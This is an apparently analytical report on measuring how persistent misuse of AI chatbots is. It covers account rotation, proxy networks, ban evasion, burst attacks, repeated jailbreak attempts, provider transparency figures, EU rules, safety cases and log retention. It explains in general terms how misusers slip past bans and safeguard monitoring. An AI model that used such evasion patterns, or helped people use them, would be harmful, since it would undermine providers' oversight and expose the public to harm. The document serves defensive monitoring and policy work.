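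A change that raises or lowers everyone's rate of misuse in the same proportion affects forecasts of the total but not the relative differences between people. For example, if safeguards improve, a per-user average measured beforehand will overstate later misuse, even if the same people remain the most active.

Grouping users by when they joined is a partial remedy. Nixon and colleagues found that newer users typically sent longer prompts, although the typical length across all requests had hardly changed. The figure for all requests gives more weight to heavy users, so it can hide a change among newcomers. A provider could compare misuse by the same group of users before and after a new model's release, and compare each new group with earlier groups at the same time since joining. This would show whether a trend came from existing users or newcomers, but it would not give a persistent rate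 that applied to future models.

### Accounts that are not people

As the first section explained, splitting one person's misuse across several accounts hides persistence. It also makes the misuse look less concentrated. Suppose each of the 100 misusers on the fixed service spreads their 520 acts a year evenly over 20 accounts. The records then show 2,000 misusers with 26 acts each, and the one-year k rises from about 0.0001 to about 0.002. If each person uses the accounts one after another, every account is active for less than three weeks.

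Commercial networks replace banned accounts on a large scale. The Hacker News (2026) reported Anthropic's finding that one proxy network reselling access to Claude had run more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. When Anthropic banned one account, another replaced it. If such a network replaced all its accounts every month, an analyst counting accounts could record more than 240,000 misusers in a year, each active for only a month.

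Sharing an account has the opposite effect, as do the shared network addresses in WildChat. Nixon and colleagues note that the heaviest users of their platform may be automated applications or proxy services. A resale network can cause both errors at once if it spreads one customer's requests over many accounts and puts several customers' requests through the same account.

Sometimes the misuser is an organisation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a romance scam, probably based in Cambodia, that used a cluster of ChatGPT accounts and connected its own software to OpenAI's models. The scammers had separate departments for finding victims, talking to them and supervising the work. If one worker left and another took over, the account activity might look like one burst ending and another beginning, even though the scam had never stopped.

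The same report shows how little of an operation one account can reveal. OpenAI banned an account linked to a person associated with Chinese law enforcement. The user had asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and ChatGPT refused. The user also had it edit status reports on a wider effort to silence critics, which appeared to involve at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake social media accounts. Those reports suggested that the campaign against the prime minister had later gone ahead without OpenAI's model. OpenAI's records would show only one user, whose misuse ended with the ban.

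Splitting or sharing accounts does not change the total number of acts, so a provider can still measure this total. To estimate concentration, it can calculate k twice, first treating every account as a separate person and then treating accounts with the same payment details, devices or working patterns as one person. A large difference between the results would show that the estimate depends heavily on how the provider links accounts. Neither calculation corrects for several people using one account.

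### Records that end with a ban

Banning an account ends its record, but the person behind it may not stop. In June 2025, OpenAI banned the ChatGPT account of a person who carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, the following February. O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice-president, wrote to the Canadian government that an automated system had detected the account and human reviewers had then examined it. The reviewers had not found evidence of credible and imminent planning that met the company's threshold for contacting the police.

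OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, the person created a second account after the ban and continued to talk to ChatGPT. OpenAI has a system for detecting people who return after a ban, but O'Leary wrote that the company discovered this account only after the person's name became public. Until then, the person had appeared in the company's records as two users, one whose activity ended in June and another with no earlier history. Neither O'Leary nor OPB describes what the person asked on the second account, so although the person evaded the ban, we don't know whether the misuse continued.

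Even when no banned user returns, bans distort estimates of persistence, because providers have more chances to detect people who misuse a service for longer. Suppose that 200 people misuse a service in January. Without bans, half would continue all year and half would stop by the end of the month. At the end of January, the provider bans 80 of the persistent misusers and 20 of the others. In March, only 20 of the original 200 are still active, so an analyst might conclude that 10% were persistent. Leaving out the banned accounts raises the estimate to 20 out of 100, or 20%, which is still below the true share of 50%.

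Medical researchers have the same problem when patients leave a study early. Standard methods for incomplete records assume that the people who left would have behaved like similar people who stayed. That assumption fails here because the provider banned people for their misuse and caught persistent misusers more often.

Without further information, the analyst can still set limits on the persistent share. It is 10% if none of the 100 banned people would have continued and 60% if all of them would have. This range includes the true value of 50% but is too wide to be much use. Randomly delaying some of the less urgent bans, as described earlier, would narrow it. Detecting returning users would also help, although the ones a provider catches may differ from those it misses.

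### A year's harm in a few days

Some misuse is too rare and too fast for any rate to describe it usefully. An automated attack like GTG-1002's, at three requests a second, would make 520 requests in less than three minutes, as many as a misuser on the fixed service makes in a year. If the worst damage happens on the first day, it makes little difference to the victims whether the attacker has a high persistent rate or is having a single burst.

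Suppose ordinary misuse of a service does 1,000 units of harm a year, and each year there is also a 5% chance of one automated attack that does 100,000 units. The long-run average is 6,000 units a year, but most years have 1,000 units and about one in twenty has 101,000. A ten-year record has a 60% chance of containing no attack, in which case the analyst would estimate the average at 1,000 units, a sixth of its true value. If the record contains one attack, the estimate is 11,000 units, nearly twice the true value.

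One attack is not enough to establish how common attacks are. If attacks occur independently at a constant rate, the 95% confidence interval for that rate after one attack in a year of records runs from about one every 40 years to more than five a year. Records from many similar services would narrow the range, but the records could quickly become outdated if a new model made attacks easier.

A provider can still measure how fast an account can act and how long the provider's monitoring takes to stop a simulated attack. At three operations a second, a delay of one hour allows 10,800 operations. The provider can also count the attacks it stops at an early stage. These are probably more common than successful attacks, so their rate is easier to estimate, but attackers who fail may be less skilled than those who succeed.

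## Which time-scale should an evaluation or a monitoring report use?

The period a misuse figure covers should depend on the decision someone will make with it, but at present it mostly depends on the reporting calendar. AI providers count banned accounts by the half-year, publish case studies when their investigations end, and measure some sensitive conversations by the week. None of these figures shows how many of the people involved come back.

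### What providers publish now

Anthropic reports twice a year how many accounts it has banned and how many appeals it has received.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals |
|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 |

The latest total is almost eight times the one before, but misuse may not have risen as much. Anthropic does not break the total down by reason, and it could also rise because of better detection or networks that open accounts in bulk. The stated grounds for bans have also become broader. For late 2024 and early 2025, Anthropic mentioned only breaches of its usage policy. When it published the next total in January 2026, it also listed breaches of its terms of service and its rules on supported regions.

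The date of a ban is weak evidence of when the misuse happened. An account that Anthropic banned in January 2026 may have broken the rules that day or throughout 2025. Every ban also adds one to a total in the millions, whatever the account had done. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* describes a subscriber who used Claude as the engineering workforce for a surveillance platform, and a ban on that account would count the same as any other.

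OpenAI mostly describes misuse through cases. Its *Trust & transparency* page gives half-yearly numbers of government requests and child-safety reports, but no total for banned accounts. According to *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), the company disrupted and reported more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025. A later OpenAI report, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), covers two clusters of ChatGPT accounts, probably from China, that produced social media posts for covert political campaigns. It describes their methods in detail but doesn't give the number of accounts or how long they had been active.

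Case studies can show persistence that a count of bans would miss, because investigators sometimes recognise an operation when it returns. For example, in October 2025 OpenAI reported "recidivism" by an influence operation that probably came from Russia. But OpenAI chooses which cases to publish, so they don't show what share of banned operations come back.

Some of OpenAI's other figures show how much the denominator matters, although they concern distress rather than misuse. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The share of messages was 0.05%, which also included implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. For signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, the shares were 0.15% of users and 0.03% of messages. A report that gave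 only the share of users would make the two problems look equally common.

Neither denominator shows whether these are the same people every week. Among people who use ChatGPT every week, a weekly share of 0.15% could mean a yearly share anywhere from 0.15% to 7.8%.

### What does EU law ask about repeat misusers?

Article 23 of the European Union's Digital Services Act, in the text published by the Council of the EU, requires online platforms to suspend users who "frequently provide manifestly illegal content", after a warning and for a reasonable period. Before suspending anyone, a platform must consider how many illegal items the person posted "within a given time frame", what share of all their posts these made up, how serious the misuse was and, where possible, what the person intended.

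Requiring both the number and the share of illegal posts is sensible, because ten out of 20 suggest something different from ten out of 10,000. But the Act defines neither "frequently" nor the time frame, so each platform chooses its own time frame and must explain its policy, with examples, in its terms and conditions.

The rule probably doesn't cover most chatbot misuse. The Act defines an online platform as a service that stores information and spreads it to the public at a user's request, which does not describe a private conversation with a chatbot. Article 23 also exempts small companies unless their platform is very large. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission classified ChatGPT as a very large online search engine (The Irish Times, *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime*, 2026). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties (Pinsent Masons,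 *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*). But the Act defines search engines separately from platforms, so this classification alone does not bring private chats under Article 23. Vermeulen and Lemoine, in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026), expect many questions about the decision to remain open until the Commission begins supervising the service.

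The Act also requires regular reports on content moderation, and platforms must include the number of suspensions under Article 23. The articles that set out these duties do not require platforms to report how many different people they suspended or how many of those people they had suspended before.

The resulting reports are hard to use for measuring persistence. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that several actions against one piece of content count separately and that warnings count as suspensions, so one person could add several actions to the total in a single day. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers eight months of 2025 and only some features of Claude.ai, while OpenAI's covers the full year and includes a video generator and a developer forum.

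### Matching the window to the decision

| Decision | Suitable period | Risk if the period is too short | Risk if it is too long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop an incident | Hours or days | Ordinary fluctuations set off alarms | The incident is over before anyone notices |
| Penalise an account | Months | One bad evening looks like a habit | Old or mistaken flags pile up |
| Forecast harm or argue that a release is safe | A year or more | A burst or a quiet spell looks permanent | The model and its users have changed |

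Short windows are better for stopping incidents. Both imagined services have 52,000 acts of misuse a year, or about 143 a day. If an attacker adds 1,000 acts in one day, that day's count rises to about eight times the average, while the yearly total rises by less than 2%.

Short-term comparisons also require fewer assumptions. When an analyst compares this Monday with last Monday, the model, the detection rules and most of the accounts are usually the same. Over a year, all three may change. OpenAI warns in its cover letter that its figures may vary between periods because of changes to products, policies or methods of measurement.

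Even so, monitoring for incidents cannot always treat each message on its own. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes cases in which a request looks harmless unless it is read alongside subtle signs of harmful intent in an earlier conversation. OpenAI's system writes short notes about the earlier conversation, keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when a serious safety concern arises. The company developed this system for cases involving self-harm and violence against others, and may explore similar methods for biology and cybersecurity.

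A provider can suspend an account for a few days after one day of misuse, with a warning, and impose a longer penalty if the misuse resumes. The provider can then interrupt a burst without waiting months to learn whether the misuse will persist. For the most dangerous misuse, it would be reasonable to impose the longer penalty immediately.

Long windows are necessary when help accumulates or when the question is who will still be misusing the service next year. Analysts can collect daily counts for each account and add them up into months and years later, so they don't need to choose between long and short windows when collecting the data. They cannot recover daily counts from a yearly total.

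A developer must decide whether to release a new model before it has a year of records. Records from earlier models can suggest how long people keep trying to misuse a model, and tests can estimate how often an attempt succeeds. The developer needs both kinds of evidence to argue that the release is safe.

### Repeated attempts in tests before release

Suppose that testers find a 0.1% chance that a forbidden request gets a harmful answer. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

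1 − (1 − 0.001)^n.

This gives 1.0% for 10 attempts and 41% for 520. Each misuser makes 10 attempts a year on the rotating service and 520 on the fixed one, counting both successful and failed requests. Both services would produce about 52 harmful answers a year, but the answers would reach different numbers of people.

| | Rotating service | Fixed service |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts in a year | 52,000 | 52,000 |
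| Expected harmful answers | 52 | 52 |
| People with at least one | About 52 | About 41 |
| People with two or more | About 0.2 | About 10 |

The rotating service is slightly more dangerous if a single answer is enough to cause harm, but the fixed service is far more dangerous if a person needs two. The two services have the same success rate per attempt, so testers who report only that rate leave out this difference.

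Even if every attempt in a test fails, someone who keeps trying may still succeed. If 1,000 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, someone who makes 520 attempts has a 79% chance of succeeding at least once.

Real attempts are not independent, so an estimate that assumes they are can be too high or too low. Suppose the 0.1% is an average over two groups, with 1% of users succeeding in a tenth of their attempts and the other 99% never succeeding. After 520 attempts each, only about 1% of users would have had a success, instead of 41%. The same happens if a few requests usually work and the rest never do, and each person keeps repeating one request.

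People may also learn from their failures. If the chance of success starts at 0.1% and doubles after every 100 attempts, someone who makes 520 attempts has about a 98% chance of at least one success. Testers who make one attempt each would not detect this learning. A provider may learn too, and lower the chance by fixing a weakness or banning the account. Tests should therefore follow the same testers over many attempts and report how their success changes.

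### How effort over time enters a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The example by Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, makes persistence part of the calculation. It concerns novices with little money who spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. The yearly risk is

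projects per year × damage per success × average chance of success.

The average chance of success depends on how the chance grows with the time a person spends, and on how much time different people are willing to spend. In this model, safeguards add time to each forbidden request, so fewer people persist long enough to finish, though success remains possible.

Suppose that ten people a year start a project that requires 100 answers, and half of those who get all the answers cause harm. Without safeguards, each person can get two useful answers a day and finish in 50 days. If safeguards add a day of work per answer, finishing takes 150 days. The benefit of the safeguards depends on how people's willingness to continue varies.

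| Time people are willing to spend | Finish without safeguards | Finish with safeguards | Reduction in expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone has the same average, 50 days | 37% | 5% | 86% |
| 25 days on average for 90% of people, 275 for the other 10% | 21% | 6% | 71% |

Within each group, the times follow an exponential distribution. The overall average is 50 days in both rows, but the safeguards work less well when a few people are much more persistent. In the second row, these people account for about 96% of those who still finish. A developer who knew only the average would overestimate the safeguards' benefit.

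Clymer and colleagues rely on experts' estimates of how long people would persist. Monitoring records could improve these estimates, but only if they cover enough time. A provider that deletes its logs after 30 days can see at most a fifth of a 150-day project at any one time.

The model assumes that people make a fixed number of requests per day for as long as a project lasts, but people may work in bursts. Someone who works on a project in only one month out of four would need about 20 months to put in 150 days of work. This gives the provider more time to notice the misuse, but also more time for its safeguards to fail.

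The paper treats a ban as a delay. During the main test, the developer leaves the testers' accounts open and adds time to their scores whenever a ban would have occurred. A separate evaluation estimates how much time to add. This is more realistic than assuming that a ban stops everyone, since some banned people open new accounts.

The safety case uses several time-scales. It expresses risk per year, while the developer tests the safeguards continuously and promises to respond within a month when risk rises towards an agreed limit. To check whether a month is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated a jailbreak that suddenly appears and defeats all the safeguards. With their example values, the risk took three months to cross the limit because people needed time to complete their projects.

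The paper calls this a toy model with highly uncertain values, and the one-month promise is arbitrary. If a person could cause large-scale harm within days, a month would be too slow, and the paper doesn't solve that problem. The calculation also treats projects as independent, although a jailbreak that spreads online would help many people at once. The simulation partly accounts for this by letting the safeguards fail for everyone simultaneously.

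### A minimum report

A provider could publish enough to distinguish bursts from persistence without releasing anyone's conversations. For each serious type of misuse, the report should include:

- The number of acts, misusers and active users in a day, a week, a month, a quarter and a year, with each shorter period inside the longer ones.
- The share of current misusers who also misused the service in earlier periods, including periods at least three months ago.
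- The covariance between people's counts in months that are far apart, divided by the product of the two means.
- The rules for linking accounts, and the results with and without linking.
- The number of misusers banned in each period, how many of them the provider later found under new accounts, and whether the other figures include them.

It should also list changes to the model, the rules and the detection methods, and calculate its error bars from the variation between users.

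The next table shows some of these figures for the two imagined services and for a mixed one, where 50 of each week's 100 misusers are always the same people and the other 50 are new every week.

| | Rotating | Mixed | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misusers in 1 week | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Misusers in 4 weeks | 400 | 250 | 100 |
| Misusers in 13 weeks | 1,300 | 700 | 100 |
| Misusers in 52 weeks | 5,200 | 2,650 | 100 |
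| Share of this week's misusers also active in a week six months ago | 0% | 50% | 100% |

The difference is already obvious after four weeks only because every burst in this example lasts exactly a week. If bursts lasted several months, the first two rows would look similar on all three services. The long gap is therefore the most important part of the report.

The share of returning misusers treats a person with one act the same as a person with a hundred. The covariance gives more weight to people with many acts. With N users, and counts x and y for each user in the two periods, the figure to publish is

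N × (sum of x × y)/(sum of x × sum of y) − 1.

It is 0 if the counts in the two periods are unrelated and −1 if nobody misuses the service in both. For two weeks six months apart, it would be −1 on the rotating service, 4,999 on the mixed one and 9,999 on the fixed one. The last two values are large because very few of the million users are misusers.

The number of active users must cover the same period as the acts of misuse. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* page reports an average of about 185.6 million monthly users of ChatGPT search in the EU over the six months to September 2026. That figure would suit a monthly rate but not a six-month one.

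### Privacy and the cost of keeping records

To report on persistent misuse, a provider must keep records of who did what for longer than it otherwise might. Current retention rules differ by product and by whether an automated system has flagged the conversation.

| Type of record | Usual limit |
|---|---|
| Chats that a user deletes from Claude or ChatGPT | 30 days |
| Abuse-monitoring logs for OpenAI's programming interface (API) | 30 days |
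| Claude conversations flagged as breaking the rules | 2 years |
| Safety scores for flagged Claude conversations | 7 years |

The Claude limits come from Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, and Anthropic applies the same two-year and seven-year limits to its commercial products. OpenAI may keep deleted chats longer for legal or security reasons and makes similar exceptions for its API logs.

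Thirty days of logs cannot show whether someone returns after three months. A provider could find out without keeping the conversations, by recording how many times each account was misused each month and whether the account was active. Thirteen months of counts are enough to compare a month with the same month a year earlier. At one byte per count, they would take up about 13 gigabytes for a billion accounts, before adding the account identifiers. Storing the counts would be cheap, but linking accounts, reviewing flagged cases and keeping the data secure would cost much more.

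Once a provider deletes conversations, nobody can check the counts based on them, which is a serious drawback. If the provider later improves its detection system, it cannot apply the new version to those conversations, so an apparent rise in misuse may only reflect better detection. If Anthropic kept each type of record for the maximum time, a safety score would outlast the conversation behind it by five years, and a mistaken score could remain on someone's record with no evidence left to correct it.

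Many flags are wrong when misuse is rare. OpenAI compares this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Long records make wrongful penalties more likely if penalties depend on a running total of flags. Suppose someone sends 1,000 innocent messages a month, an automated system wrongly flags one message in 10,000, and the provider bans anyone with three flags. If errors are independent, this person has a 0.4% chance of reaching three flags in three months, but a 43% chance in two years and a 99% chance in seven. Old flags should therefore expire, or the provider should consider the share of a person's messages that are flagged as well as the number of flags.

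Other errors recur for the same person. A crime novelist whose drafts look like real plans may be flagged every month and so appear in the data as an extremely persistent misuser. Comparing distant months cannot remove this error, so someone has to read a sample of the flagged conversations before the provider deletes them.

Appeals provide some evidence about mistaken bans. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans after 398,000 appeals, or about 11%, compared with about 3% in the previous half-year. These figures cannot give the overall error rate, because people who appeal are not a random sample of those banned. Fair appeals also require evidence. Where the Digital Services Act's rules on platforms apply, users have at least six months to complain about a suspension, so a provider that deleted the relevant conversation after 30 days might struggle to justify its decision.

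Long-term records can also harm people who have done nothing wrong. A list of accounts flagged for trying to make weapons or sexual images would be damaging if it leaked, and governments can request data a company holds. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI received 146 government requests for the content of users' data and 620 for other information. The Digital Services Act does not require companies to monitor everything their users do, so much of the record-keeping needed for the minimum report would be voluntary.

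Businesses have already resisted longer retention. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that Anthropic required business customers to accept 30 days of storage to use Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic dropped the requirement less than three months after launching the models, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*.

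OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) proposes a technical compromise in which a system looks for patterns across related interactions while the conversations stay in storage the customer controls, or under encryption keys only the customer holds. OpenAI's staff see the type and severity of a suspected problem but not the conversation.

In principle, a similar system could calculate the figures for the minimum report and send the provider only the totals. It would need a stable label for each person who uses the customer's product, because one business account may serve thousands of people. The provider would also need a way to check that the customer kept the records intact, since the customer might itself be the misuser.
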